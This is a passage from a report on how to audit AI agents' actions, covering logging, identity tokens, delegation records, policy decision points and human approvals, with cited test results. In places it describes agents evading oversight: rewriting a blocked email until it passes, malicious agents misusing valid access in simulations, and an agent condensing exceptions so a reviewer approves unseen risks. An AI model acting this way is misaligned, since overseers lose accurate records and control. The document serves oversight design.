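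| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | *Structural policy decidability rate:* share of policies that the record can settle either way. *Audit detection latency:* time from a violation until the record is enough to determine it. |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | *Attribution completeness:* share of actions with a full chain from the component that acted back to whoever started the task. *Attribution chain depth:* average length of the recovered chain. |
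| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | *Integrity strength:* 0 for no protection, 1 for append-only, 2 for hash-chained, 3 for signed. *Verification cost:* time and computing needed to check the whole record. |

Suppose a run includes ten policy-relevant actions. The log contains eight of them, and each entry keeps three of the five fields needed to reconstruct the action:

`action coverage rate = 8/10 = 0.8`

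`record fidelity = 3/5 = 0.6`

In the run where a policy check blocked the agent's first email, the agent rewrote the email and got a person's approval before sending it. If this run has five one-step phases (attempt, block, rewrite, approval, send) and the log shows only the send, the phase coverage is 1/5 = 0.2 and the gap burden is 4 steps. The gap burden is useful because a log that covers 90% of the phases may be missing one step or a thousand.

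Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if seven of the metrics reach thresholds that each deployment sets for itself. Detection latency, chain depth and verification cost only describe how difficult the audit will be. The definition covers structural policies, such as "this tool requires prior approval", which a program can check from recorded fields, but not rules that depend on meaning, such as "disclose nothing that could identify the customer".

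The action coverage rate divides by the number of actions that actually took place. The log can't supply that number, so an auditor needs an independent record or a test run with known actions. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set the thresholds, and any coverage threshold below 1 is too lenient for a claim about every action. At 0.99, a system could pass as auditable with one email in a hundred missing from the record. A firm with no written policies gets a perfect decidability score by convention.

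### Whether all five are necessary

Nian and colleagues argue that all five dimensions are necessary because a verdict that lacks any one of them is incomplete or untrustworthy. One way to test this is the method in *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a study of what a record of an institutional decision should contain. Brandes removes one item from a record, keeps the others, and asks what a reader can no longer do.

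Action recoverability is clearly necessary for checking the March emails, because without the recipient and the attachment's hash, the auditor has nothing to compare with the grant. Policy checkability is also necessary for any claim about compliance, and one missing field can make a policy uncheckable.

Lifecycle coverage is only partly necessary. The auditor could clear tx-19 without knowing whether the agent had first tried to send something else, because approval is the only earlier phase that matters under P-7. To support a claim about procedure, such as that the agent never keeps rewriting a blocked email until it gets through, the firm would also have to record the blocked attempts.

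The case for responsibility attribution is also mixed. The auditor established that tx-23 violated P-7 without tracing the full chain of responsibility, but couldn't decide on the fourth email in state E because nobody knew who had sent it. Checking compliance therefore requires knowing who the immediate sender was, while the rest of the chain matters for assigning responsibility.

Evidence integrity is necessary in the sense that an auditor has to be able to rely on the record, but the proposed scale doesn't measure that very well. The signed agent log in state E would get the top score even though an email may be missing from it. An unsigned gateway log could score 0 and still be better evidence, provided the agent's team can't change it.

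So all five dimensions are necessary for the full verdict that Nian and colleagues define, but this is almost true by construction, because they derived each dimension from one part of that verdict. Narrower claims can be checked with fewer. Nian and colleagues also argue that the five are enough, because any sixth dimension would either reduce to one of them or, like privacy, be a constraint on how to collect evidence, but they acknowledge that they have no formal proof.

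The independence of the record's writer could plausibly be a sixth, since none of the ten metrics depends on who wrote the record. Zhao and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the earlier paper, treat independence as a refinement of action coverage. That is reasonable, but a firm that reported only the original metrics could leave independence out.

When the record is written may also matter. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) largely agrees with the five dimensions but relies mainly on a certificate that the system produces for each action at the moment of decision, and less on evidence assembled afterwards. Brandes gives a reason to prefer this: a reader can't tell an accurate later explanation from a rationalization.

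Early records can still be empty or false. When Brandes tested a machine-readable format for decision records on invented examples, its validator rejected every record that lacked a required field but accepted one in which the claim, rule, scope and limits were present but blank. A record with false contents passed the validator and three stricter checks.

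## Tool logs tied to identities

Every verdict on the March emails depended on matching an action to an agent, a user and a grant. An auditor can make that match only if the harness, tool or gateway wrote down enough when the call ran. Suppose Alvarez asks the document agent to email another summary to outside counsel on 11 March. A weak log entry for this email might read:

`2026-03-11T14:20:09Z svc-docs send_email status=200`

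From this, an auditor learns that some program with access to the `svc-docs` account called the email tool, and that the tool reported no error. An adequate entry for the same email has more fields:

```
time          2026-03-11T14:20:09.412Z
agent         spiffe://firm.example/doc-agent
version       2.4.1
on_behalf_of  user:alvarez
tool          send_email
to            counsel@example.org
attachment    sha256:71be...c04
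correlation   tx-40
result        accepted, message-id a81@firm.example
```

The recipient and the attachment's hash are the arguments that determine the call's effect, and an auditor compares them with the grant. The entry includes the version because a firm can replace the model or rewrite the standing instructions without renaming the agent. If the firm says it fixed a fault on 10 March, the auditor needs the version to tell whether this email came from the repaired agent. The `on_behalf_of` field can also identify a system, such as a nightly batch job. "Accepted" means only that the tool took the request, so the entry includes a message identifier that the auditor can use to find the matching entry in the mail gateway's log.

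Logging tool calls in detail need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against a policy, and stores the tool's name, full arguments, output and time. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. Its records identify the program that made the call, but not the full chain of users and agents behind it.

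### How the agent and the user get into the log

If the harness fills in the `agent` field from its own settings file, the log contains whatever the operator typed there. The log is more reliable if the tool copies the agent's name from a credential it has verified.

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), explain how to do this with existing standards. The main one is OAuth 2.0, a widely used framework that lets a program act for a user without having the user's password. For the email to counsel, it would work like this:

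1. Alvarez signs in to the authorization server and approves the agent's request to send mail.
2. The authorization server returns a code to the agent. The agent proves its own identity with a short-lived credential and trades the code for an access token.
3. The agent presents the token to the email tool, which checks it before acting.

The token might contain:

```
client_id  spiffe://firm.example/doc-agent
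sub        user:alvarez
aud        email-tool
scope      mail.send
```

Here `client_id` identifies the agent and `sub` (subject) identifies the user it acts for. The other two fields identify the service that should accept the token and the permission it grants. The draft forbids giving the model access to any credentials, since instructions hidden in a document could cause it to reveal them. The rule also helps the auditor, because the names the tool copies into its log don't come from text the model wrote.

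The email tool may have to call another service, such as an archive that keeps copies. It could forward the agent's token, but Kasselman and colleagues advise against this because it makes theft and misuse easier. With *token exchange*, the tool instead trades the agent's token for a new one that only the archive should accept. The new token can still name Alvarez as the subject and list the programs acting for Alvarez in a nested `act` (actor) field.

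A *transaction token* is narrower, since it is valid only for a single transaction among a company's internal services. Its issuer adds a unique transaction identifier and details such as the amount of a payment. A thief who found the token in a log file couldn't reuse it with a larger amount. The token also ties the payer, the amount and the correlation identifier together for an auditor. But for security, services should log only the token's identifier or hash, so the amount still needs its own field in the log.

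Tool logs can't show who acted when several agents or people share an account. Suppose the document agent, a billing agent and two engineers all send email with the same API key, a fixed secret that the email tool accepts from anyone who has it. The gateway then logs `svc-docs` for every email, so an auditor who found an unexplained one, like the fourth email in Zhao and colleagues' state E, couldn't narrow down which of the four sent it. Kasselman and colleagues call static keys an "antipattern" for agent identity because they don't identify who is using them, usually stay valid for a long time, and are hard to replace.

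Registering every new agent with every authorization server takes work for platforms that host many agents for each customer. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from Anthropic, proposes that the authorization server trust the platform once and then accept its agents. Each agent still gets its own identifier, which the platform never reassigns. If it reused one, an old log entry could point to an agent that didn't exist when the logged action happened. The identifiers reveal nothing about the agents, so an auditor would need the platform's list of which identifier belonged to which agent. The platform would have to keep that list for as long as anyone keeps the logs.

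### The IETF draft's minimum audit record

Kasselman and colleagues set out seven items that audit events must record at a minimum. Applied to the email, they might look like this:

| Required item | Entry for the email |
|---|---|
| Authenticated agent identifier | `spiffe://firm.example/doc-agent` |
| User or system that delegated the task, if any | `user:alvarez` |
| Resource or tool | `email-tool` |
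| Action requested and authorization decision | `send`, allowed |
| Timestamp and correlation identifier | 14:20:09, `tx-40` |
| Security assessment or risk state that influenced the decision | Software integrity check passed |
| Remediation or revocation events, and their cause | None |

This is far better than the weak entry, but a firm could fill in all seven items without recording who received the email. The list doesn't mention the call's arguments or result, or the agent's version. One could read "action requested" as including the recipient, but an entry of "send, allowed" would seem to comply.

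In partial defence of the list, it concerns authorization decisions, and the draft separately requires enough monitoring to reconstruct an agent's behaviour afterwards. But the draft doesn't specify which fields that reconstruction needs, and a firm that treats the seven items as a checklist will probably stop there. Another draft on the IETF's site criticizes the list for not including a record format, which leaves each implementer to invent one. Logs from two vendors could then both meet the minimum and still be hard to compare.

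The seven items come from the July 2026 version of Kasselman and colleagues' draft. According to the IETF's page for the draft, the working group on workload identity has since adopted it, and `draft-ietf-wimse-aims` replaced it in September. The group will develop the text, but adoption does not mean that the IETF has approved it, so the minimum could still change.

### Logging in the Model Context Protocol

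Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a client on the agent's side sends requests to a server that offers the tools. Duraphe's *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* describes MCP as the de facto standard for connecting agents to data sources.

The current specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), dates from 28 July and gives servers a standard way to send log messages to clients. Each message has a severity level, an optional logger name, and arbitrary JSON data. A server could include the user and the recipient in that data, but the format doesn't require it.

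The messages also go to the agent's side, which is unhelpful for an audit. The client chooses the logging level with each request. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Logging* page for PHP developers, a client that names no level receives no messages. The team under audit therefore decides whether this log exists. A server can also keep its own log, which would be more valuable to an auditor.

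MCP's maintainers have deprecated the feature and could remove it as early as 28 July 2027. The Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features* page for Python developers states, "Nothing in-protocol replaces it." The maintainers tell developers to use OpenTelemetry or a program's ordinary error output instead. Developers who switch to OpenTelemetry will still have to turn on the recording of tool arguments.

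The July revision of the Model Context Protocol also removed sessions and their identifiers (*Key Changes*, 2026). A server that needs to connect one call with the next now issues its own handle, which the client sends back as an ordinary tool argument. A log that omits arguments therefore loses the value that links the calls.

The revision improves how identity is handled. Duraphe notes that a firm can now use its existing identity provider, such as Okta, to decide which agents may reach which systems. Firms that adopt this should get better identity information in their logs. However, IAMDevBox, a blog about identity management, cites an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on static API keys and only 8.5% used OAuth. These figures are secondhand, and they describe published code, so the shares among servers that firms run could be quite different.

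### Where attribution breaks in a chain of agents

Attribution gets harder when one agent hands work to another. Nian and colleagues describe agent A delegating a task to agent B, which uses a third-party skill that calls an outside service. The service returns sensitive data. If the log contains only B's call, B appears responsible, and the auditor can't see that A started the task or that the skill was picked during the run.

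*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026, September revision), an IETF draft, gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled, and has to find out which of the three agents was at fault before asking for a refund.

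They propose four types of record:

- **Interaction records** contain what the user asked for, approved or refused.
- **Action records** describe what took effect at a tool or service.
- **Delegation records** describe who gave authority to whom, and with what limits.
- **Authorization transition records** describe changes in permission, such as an approval or a revocation.

All four share an audit context, which travels with each request in a token or in HTTP headers. It contains an identifier for the whole task, the identifier of the event that led to this one, and the list of parties that have delegated so far. Parties can add to the delegation chain but can't remove or reorder earlier entries. For the flight, the records could look like this:

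```
int-1  parent: none   user -> own agent: "a cheap flight"
del-2  parent: int-1  own agent -> agency's agent: economy, max 200 euros
del-3  parent: del-2  agency's agent -> airline's agent: business class
act-4  parent: del-3  airline's agent books business class, 1,140 euros
```

The auditor can work backwards from the ticket and see that the agency's agent dropped the price limit, but only because the delegation records include the fare class and the price. The draft's sample records contain less detail. Its delegation record has a scope of `email.send` and an expiry time, and its action record shows that an agent created a calendar event but not which event or who was invited. With records like these, the user could list every agent that handled the booking but could not tell which one changed "cheap" to "business class".

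The samples are only placeholders, so later versions may add the missing values. Those versions will also need to define the fields the same way other drafts do. The sample token puts the agent in the `sub` field, but Kasselman and colleagues put the user there, so an auditor who confused the two conventions would blame the wrong party.

The chain also depends on every participant. On an IETF mailing list, the engineer Sweeney asked for guidance on chains in which one step uses cookies, API keys or custom session tokens, none of which OAuth covers. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the operators collude. A shared identifier also reduces privacy because it lets services link a user's activity across companies. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the identifier so that only certain auditors can read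 it, or using a different one for each service where nobody needs to match the records.

A standard way to connect a user's intent with the resulting actions across organizations probably won't arrive soon. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, argued that existing logs, traces and authorization systems have no common way to do this, and asked the IETF to hold a session on forming a working group. The IETF declined the request on 6 July 2026, and the September draft is still the work of two individuals.

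### How much the links between records help

In *Agent-Canary-Mas*, Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested whether linked records make it easier to find the responsible agent. They ran simulated business tasks over three agent communication protocols, A2A, ANP and BCS. In each task, one agent with valid credentials misused its ordinary access. In a finance task, for example, a coordinator needs to know whether a batch of payments has been approved. A malicious service advertises itself as the one to ask, the coordinator selects it, and a third agent may then prepare the payments based on a false answer.

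For each run that ended in harm, Liu and colleagues gave the same model two versions of the evidence and asked it to name the agents responsible. One version contained only the logs that the protocol's software produces. The other added links between which agent was selected, what it delivered, which agent used the result, and what happened next. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of named agents that were responsible) and recall (the share of responsible agents that the model named):

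`F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)`

| Protocol | Protocol logs only | With links |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | 20.0% | 100.0% |
| ANP | 0.0% | 93.9% |
| BCS | 69.0% | 92.6% |
| Average | 29.7% | 95.5% |

The zero for ANP is surprising because its logs record identity well. They cover how agents found and authenticated each other and whether each call succeeded. They don't link a result to the agent that relied on it, so the model could identify which agents had communicated but not which agent's answer had caused the harm.

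BCS did better because a central coordinator logs the routing and the outputs. Even so, its logs scored only 11.1% on attacks that put the wrong agent in a role. They recorded that the agent had joined the session, but not how it was selected or whether it was authorized for that role.

The scores with links are probably close to the best that could be expected in practice, because Liu and colleagues designed both the attacks and the additional records, and a single test system collected evidence from every agent. In the flight example, by contrast, three companies would each hold part of the evidence.

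### Recovering identities from the text alone

Sometimes the logs are out of reach entirely, for instance because someone pasted a report by several agents into an email and deleted their names. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, tested a method for such cases called implicit execution tracing. It is a form of watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in a text:

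1. Each agent has its own key. As the agent writes, software slightly raises the odds of some tokens and lowers those of others, in a pattern that depends on the key and the preceding tokens.
2. An auditor who holds all the keys later scores how well each token fits each agent's pattern. A single token reveals little, so the auditor averages the scores over a window of *w* tokens.
3. The auditor looks for places where the lead of the best-fitting agent over the runner-up shifts, marks a boundary there, and assigns each segment to the agent that fits it best.

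If x(j, a) is the score of token j for agent a, the average for the window that starts at token t is:

`f(t, a) = [x(t, a) + x(t+1, a) + ... + x(t+w−1, a)] / w`

In conversations among four to six agents, this method assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, which worked from the text without keys, assigned less than 33% correctly. The watermark did not significantly change the accuracy of a small Llama model on arithmetic and school mathematics problems.

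Knowing who wrote what is only a step towards knowing who caused a failure. Nian, Cao and colleagues therefore used a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs in which the responsible agent is known. A model searched each transcript for that agent in one of three ways: reading it all at once, going step by step, or repeatedly halving the part under suspicion. These are the shares of runs in which it named the right agent:

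| Search method | Names present, no tracing | Names removed, no tracing | Names removed, with tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54.3% | 4.2% | 24.5% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% |
| Repeated halving | 44.1% | 0.0% | 22.0% |

Tracing recovered roughly half of the accuracy that the names had provided, but the model still named the wrong agent, or none, in more than three-quarters of the runs. It found the exact step where things went wrong at most 15% of the time. An investigator could use the result as a lead but shouldn't assign blame based on it.

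The method also requires every agent to cooperate before anything goes wrong. The software has to be able to adjust the model's token probabilities, which many firms that rent a model from a provider can't do. Heavy rewriting gradually erases the signal, and Nian, Cao and colleagues didn't test it against deliberate attempts to remove or forge it. Even an intact watermark identifies only the agent that wrote the text, so if one agent drafts an email and another chooses the recipient and sends it, the watermark won't identify the sender.

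## Records of policy decisions and human approvals

An auditor who knows which agent sent an email, and for whom, still has to find out whether the firm's policy permitted it. Tool logs seldom help, because they record what the tool did but not which rules applied. A firm gets better evidence if a separate service checks each tool call against the policy before it runs and stores the decision.

### How a policy decision point works

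The usual name for such a service is a *policy decision point* (PDP). When the model proposes a tool call, the harness or a gateway sends the PDP a description of it and waits for an answer. According to *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026), the description names the organization, the caller's role and identity, the tool, the arguments, the target, and a few counters of recent calls. The PDP compares all this with a written policy and returns allow, deny or "needs approval", which means that a person has to agree first. For the document agent's email of 11 March, the exchange might look like this:

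```
proposed call   agent=doc-agent  user=alvarez  tool=send_email
                to=counsel@example.org  attachment=sha256:71be...c04
                emails_last_hour=3
decision        needs approval (external recipient, attachment)
```

A policy decision point (PDP) may also return modified arguments, for example with an access key removed. The record then needs both the original and modified arguments, because the call that runs differs from the one the model proposed.

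Rules that apply to the same call can conflict. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) resolves these conflicts with a fixed order in which deny overrides review and review overrides allow. An action that matches no rule goes to a person, as does one that would otherwise be allowed but lacks a required document, such as a current change approval. An agent therefore can't get an action allowed by leaving evidence out.

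Checks like these can be fast. The Aegis firewall, which Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) introduced in *AEGIS*, also scans the text of a call's arguments for signs of an attack. In tests reported by Nian and colleagues, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set before they took effect and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, such as database reads. Its median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than about 23 milliseconds. In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) measured a median of 53 milliseconds for a similar check that also produces a signed record, which is far less time than a model takes to respond.

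The perfect score on attacks is weaker evidence than it looks. A firewall that misses 6% of all attacks would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 48 in a random sample (0.94^48 ≈ 0.05). These 48 weren't a random sample, and some of the people reporting the result are developers of Aegis. At a false alarm rate of 1.2%, a month with 10,000 harmless calls would produce about 120 false alarms.

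### What it takes to re-run a decision

An auditor may doubt that the PDP was right to allow an email. The direct test is to give the same policy the same inputs and see whether the same answer comes out. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a control layer designed with this in mind and prints the record of one decision about an email:

| Field | Value | What an auditor needs it for |
|---|---|---|
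| Action hash | `6f3c8c1a...d2b9` | To confirm which action the PDP judged |
| Policy version | `policies:v12` | To load the rules in force at the time |
| State digest | `9b7e01...11a0` | To confirm what state the system was in |
| Decision | `DEFER` (wait for a person) | To compare with the new result |
| Time | `1737169200` | To place the decision before or after other events |
| Previous record's hash | `b5a92d...e410` | To detect later changes to the sequence |

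With the same action, policy and state, the re-run returns `DEFER` again. In Fatmi's example, the result also changes to `DENY` after someone tightens the policy, and again after the state changes. An auditor who tested a March email against June's rules could therefore report a violation that never happened.

The record is compact because it contains hashes, but nobody can recover an email or a policy from its hash. So the firm also has to keep the action itself, the text of version 12, and the system state. An auditor can then use the hashes to confirm that these match the record.

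Faramesh also normalizes each call before hashing it. In its example, three versions of the email get the same hash even though their fields are in different orders and one has an extra space after the body text. This stops trivial formatting differences from changing the decision, but a matching hash doesn't guarantee an identical email.

Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used policy engine, stores the actual input to each decision. According to Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*, it also records an identifier for the decision, the revision of the policy bundle, the result and the time. Some policies also use sources whose responses can change, such as a web service. OPA has a field that stores these responses, so an auditor can repeat the decision without querying the source again.

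Several OPA settings can remove data needed for a re-run. If an entry is too large to upload, OPA drops the stored answers from outside sources and sends the rest. Masking rules can erase sensitive inputs, although the entry lists the erased fields. Drop rules discard whole entries, and one example in the documentation discards every request that a particular rule allowed. This saves a lot of space, but auditors usually care most about allowed requests because those could take effect.

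Firms can use stored decisions to test policy changes as well as to conduct audits. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues suggest running old requests through a proposed policy before activating it, to see which actions it would newly allow, deny or send to a person.

### Storing the decision before acting on it

A decision record must be saved reliably as well as contain the right fields. A policy decision point (PDP) depends on databases and networks, which can fail just after it returns "allow". The agent then sends its email, but no record of the decision survives.

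Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a PDP that rules this out by storing each decision before it answers. If it can't store the decision, it returns an error instead. Depending on its settings, the software that asked for the decision then either refuses the call (*fails closed*) or runs it anyway (*fails open*). In Oathpost, the product Shaw tested, failing open also leaves a marker that the call ran without a decision.

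Shaw introduced 13 types of fault while the PDP was handling requests, such as killing the database, cutting the network or filling the disk, and included a control with no fault. Shaw ran each of these 14 conditions five times, for 75 seconds at about 30 requests a second, for a total of 70 runs and 155,946 requests. The test client kept its own list of the answers it received, and Shaw compared that list with the stored records.

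The client received 125,112 decisions, and every one had exactly one matching record. To check that the comparison could detect a loss, Shaw then repeated the database crash with a riskier setting, under which the database reports an entry as saved before it is on disk. The records of seven decisions that the client had received were lost, with at least one loss in each of five runs. The hash chain still passed verification every time, because the lost entries were the newest and all the remaining links were intact.

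Records without a completed call were much more common. In 287 cases, the PDP stored a decision but the client never got an answer. Another 4,548 answers arrived after two seconds, when Oathpost's ordinary client software would already have timed out. Shaw writes that the chain lists "decisions, not executions", so an auditor still needs the mail gateway's log to learn whether an allowed email was sent.

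Another test used Oathpost's ordinary client software and 17,810 calls. When the software was set to fail closed, no call ran without a stored "allow" decision, even when Shaw killed the database, the cache or the policy decision point.

Storing the record first took about 45% of the server's time per decision, or 12.9 of 28.6 milliseconds under light load. It also limits volume, because the PDP has to add entries to each customer's chain one at a time. One customer could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second with 99% of answers arriving within half a second, although the rate ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 across repetitions. When Shaw added a tenth of a second to every exchange with the database, the rate fell to about one decision a second. A firm with a single document agent would probably never notice these limits, but one with hundreds of busy agents might.

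Failing closed also stops legitimate work during an outage, which may be why some firms prefer to fail open. Oathpost fails open by default, so a firm that wants a record behind every action has to change that setting.

Shaw built the system under test and ran everything on one laptop. The faults didn't include a power cut or a dishonest administrator, so the clean result covers only ordinary software and network failures.

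### Why one missing field can block many verdicts

An auditor has only what the log recorded, not the whole request that the policy decision point (PDP) had when it decided. Nian and colleagues give the example of a rule that forbids external network calls after access to a certain class of data unless the data has been sanitized first. To check this rule, an auditor needs a record of the data's class, the order of the steps, and whether the data was sanitized. If the log format has no field for data class, the auditor can't check this or any other rule about data classes, no matter how many entries the log has.

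Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition. If even one field that a policy requires is missing from the records of every step that could help to decide whether a run complied, the verdict is undecidable. As in Lemma 1 of *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a compliant run and a violating one could leave identical logs, here because they differ only in the missing field.

The proposition is a little too strict in practice, because a missing field only prevents verdicts that depend on its value. If the log lost the hash of an email's attachment, but a complete grant log contains no grant for the recipient, then the email broke P-7 whatever the attachment was. The proposition would make this verdict undecidable because a required field is missing, whereas the three-valued method of Garg and colleagues could find the violation.

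A stored decision can partly make up for a missing field. If a masking rule erased an email's recipient, the log may still show that the PDP allowed the email under version 3 of the policy. The auditor can report this approval but has to trust that the PDP applied the policy correctly.

### Rules about meaning

Some rules, such as the one against disclosing anything that could identify the customer, don't correspond to any field. An email that refers to "the only dentist in the village" contains no name but identifies the customer to anyone who knows the village. Whether the email breaks the rule depends partly on what the recipient already knows, which isn't in any log.

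Firms can turn part of such a rule into something a program can check, such as a ban on passport numbers. They can also have a model estimate how likely each email is to identify someone, and block those above a threshold. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing such scores as inputs, so that an auditor can re-run the decision without calling the model again. The re-run can confirm that the system applied the threshold correctly, but not that the score was right. The proposed design can check whether required evidence is present, where it came from, and whether it agrees with other recorded facts, but it passes questions of substance to a person.

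Fixed rules may also match human judgement less well than a model. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested several systems on 150 cases based on EU and Austrian regulation, where two people had independently agreed on every answer. The rule-based systems were conservative, and a language model, Gemma 4 31B, came closer to the human answers. Using a model for these judgements may give a firm better decisions, but they will be harder to reproduce.

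### Confirmations and grants

When the PDP answers "needs approval", the firm needs evidence that a person agreed. Firms can offer several records as proof of this, and they differ a lot in strength:

| Record | Who writes it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation in a chat window | The agent's own interface | The interface logged a click under Alvarez's account |
| Grant with the scope `mail.send` | The authorization server | Alvarez let the agent send email |
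| Grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash | The authorization server | Alvarez approved sending this file to this recipient |

The email to `press@example.net` violated P-7 because it had only a confirmation. Zhao and colleagues point out that, similarly, under the IETF's draft on agent identity, such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

Zhao and colleagues also prove that the weaker records can't support a claim of full approval (Corollary 2). The policy in question requires a person to approve each action together with its effect-setting arguments. If the independent records fail to show such an approval for even one action, no sound decision rule can return "supported". The proof considers both possibilities:

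1. If the claim is false, "supported" would be the wrong verdict.
2. If the claim is true, imagine a second history that differs only in that nobody gave this approval. The independent records never showed the approval, so they can be the same in both histories. The agent's log can be the same too, because the agent's interface can log a confirmation that no person gave.
3. The claim is now true in one history and false in the other, while the records are identical. By Lemma 1, a sound rule has to return "undecidable".

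The second step still holds under the assumption that the audited party never invents actions, because that assumption doesn't apply to approvals. The proof also covers the grant with the scope `mail.send`. In the second history, Alvarez allowed the agent to send email but never approved this recipient.

A firm can enforce the link between an approval and an action as well as record it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the mail gateway check the grant before delivering an email. In Faramesh, a tool runs a call only if it comes with a signed permit for that call's hash. Fatmi reports that all 10,000 attempts to reuse an old permit for a different action failed.

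### Whether a rejection stops the work

A record that someone clicked "Reject" shows what the person decided, but the action may have gone ahead anyway. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how often rejected actions still happen and whether approved work gets done. They looked for faults in the model, the harness and the surrounding workflow, and judged each run by its effects instead of by the agent's report.

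In the first test, GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 each handled 100 cases from a simulated shop, such as a request to cancel an order. Each case ran once with an approval and once with a rejection. None of the 300 rejected actions took place, which is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3.7% for each model.

Seven of the 300 approved cases remained unfinished. In one, the agent cancelled the first of two orders and then asked again about the second, which the user had already approved. Another was more defensible because the agent had found a price difference and asked the user to confirm it.

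Harnesses lost approved work much more often. Deng and colleagues kept the model's calls fixed, so any loss had to come from the harness, the software around the model. In Google's Agent Development Kit, they approved two cancellations in one reply. In all three tasks they tried, and with calls from all three models, the harness carried out only one. CrewAI, another agent framework, saved the approvals but never ran 336 of 672 approved actions because it didn't reschedule them after certain pauses. It ran none of the actions in the 672 rejected cases. After Deng and colleagues repaired the scheduling code, all 672 approved actions ran.

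The failures to stop rejected work came from automated workflows. Deng and colleagues replayed public workflows built with n8n, a tool for connecting services into fixed sequences of steps. Of the 59 workflows in which they could compare an approval with a rejection, 55 stopped after a rejection and four continued. One sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production, and one published a social media post, all without checking which button the person had pressed. The fourth followed its rejection branch but wrote the status "Approved".

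An inspection that only looked for an approval step would have passed all four. Deng and colleagues chose workflows whose approval paths they could interpret, so 4 in 59 isn't an estimate of the rate in workflows generally. The four cases do show that an auditor shouldn't treat a logged rejection as proof that nothing happened. For the document agent, the auditor would search the gateway log for deliveries that match the rejected email, and would also check that each approved email was sent.

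### Approvals that the case has outgrown

An approval that was valid when a person gave it can also be wrong by the time the agent acts. Bhadane and colleagues describe an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without a senior reviewer. It approves a claim for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval record is genuine and still shows the claim as approved, but the payment now needs a senior reviewer's approval.

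To deal with this, they distinguish an *approval*, which is a recorded decision, from an *allowance*, which is the system's current permission to proceed. Each decision has a *read set*, which lists every fact and rule version the decision relied on and their values at the time. When something in the read set changes, the allowance lapses and the system decides again. The system also checks again immediately before the payment. If the estimate later returns to $4,800, the old allowance stays invalid because the log still contains the change.

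Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 scripted cases in which 15 approvals became outdated. Their system caught all 15, stopping 14 actions before they started and compensating for one that had already taken effect. A comparison system that never rechecked approvals caught none. This result is little evidence of how the design compares with existing products, since a simple check of the amount at payment time would have caught the $7,200 claim. Beyond such a check, the read set provides a record of what the earlier approver relied on.

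Tests of a working framework suggest that the problem also occurs outside scripted examples. Deng and colleagues approved bank transfers in Agno, another agent framework, on condition that enough money stayed in reserve. Another payment then used up the reserve, but all four approved transfers still went ahead. In a second test, the user withdrew one transfer and approved a different one. In all four cases where the user had originally approved the first transfer, Agno executed that transfer before processing the withdrawal. The same faults appeared with all three models.

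To audit an outdated approval, an auditor needs the values it was based on and the times of any later changes to them. If the record says only "approved by Alvarez, 10:02", the auditor can't tell whether Alvarez approved the $4,800 claim or the $7,200 one.

### Whether people read what they approve

The main objection to asking for more approvals is that people stop reading the requests. A document agent that sends 400 emails a month would show Alvarez about 20 requests every working day, nearly all of them harmless. Alvarez could easily get used to clicking "Approve" without reading. The grant log would then show an approval for every email, even though the human check provided almost no protection.

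Zhao and colleagues accept that approving actions one at a time may encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion without checking it. They propose using the batch grant that P-7 already allows, since an auditor can still match each email to it. Batching reduces the number of clicks, but someone still has to open every document, because approving 40 unread files at once is no safer than approving them separately.

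Asking people only about unusual cases probably helps more. The policy could allow routine summaries to outside counsel automatically and require a person to approve everything else. The firm could then no longer claim that a person approves every external email, and more would depend on the policy being right.

Better checks can also increase the number of approval requests. In the 42-case replay, re-checking old approvals raised the share of actions sent to a person from 11.6% to 32.6%. One of the extra requests was unnecessary because the amount had changed but stayed within the same limit. The replay and the approvals in Deng and colleagues' tests were scripted, so neither shows how quickly real reviewers lose attention.

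Records can at least show what the reviewer had a chance to read. In another of Bhadane and colleagues' examples, an insurance agent condenses three separate exceptions to the underwriting guidelines into "one material issue", and a junior underwriter approves the policy from that summary. Their design stores a fingerprint of the displayed information with each human decision. If the firm also keeps the displayed text, an auditor can see that the underwriter never had the three exceptions on screen. The time between display and click would also be useful, because someone who approved 400 emails at two seconds each almost certainly didn't open the attachments, although a slower click doesn't prove that they did.

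## Prompt, retrieval and reasoning traces

An auditor judging an agent's choice needs the text that the model had received when it made that choice, just as an auditor judging an approval needs to know what the reviewer had on screen. The user's prompt is only a small part of the text the model receives.

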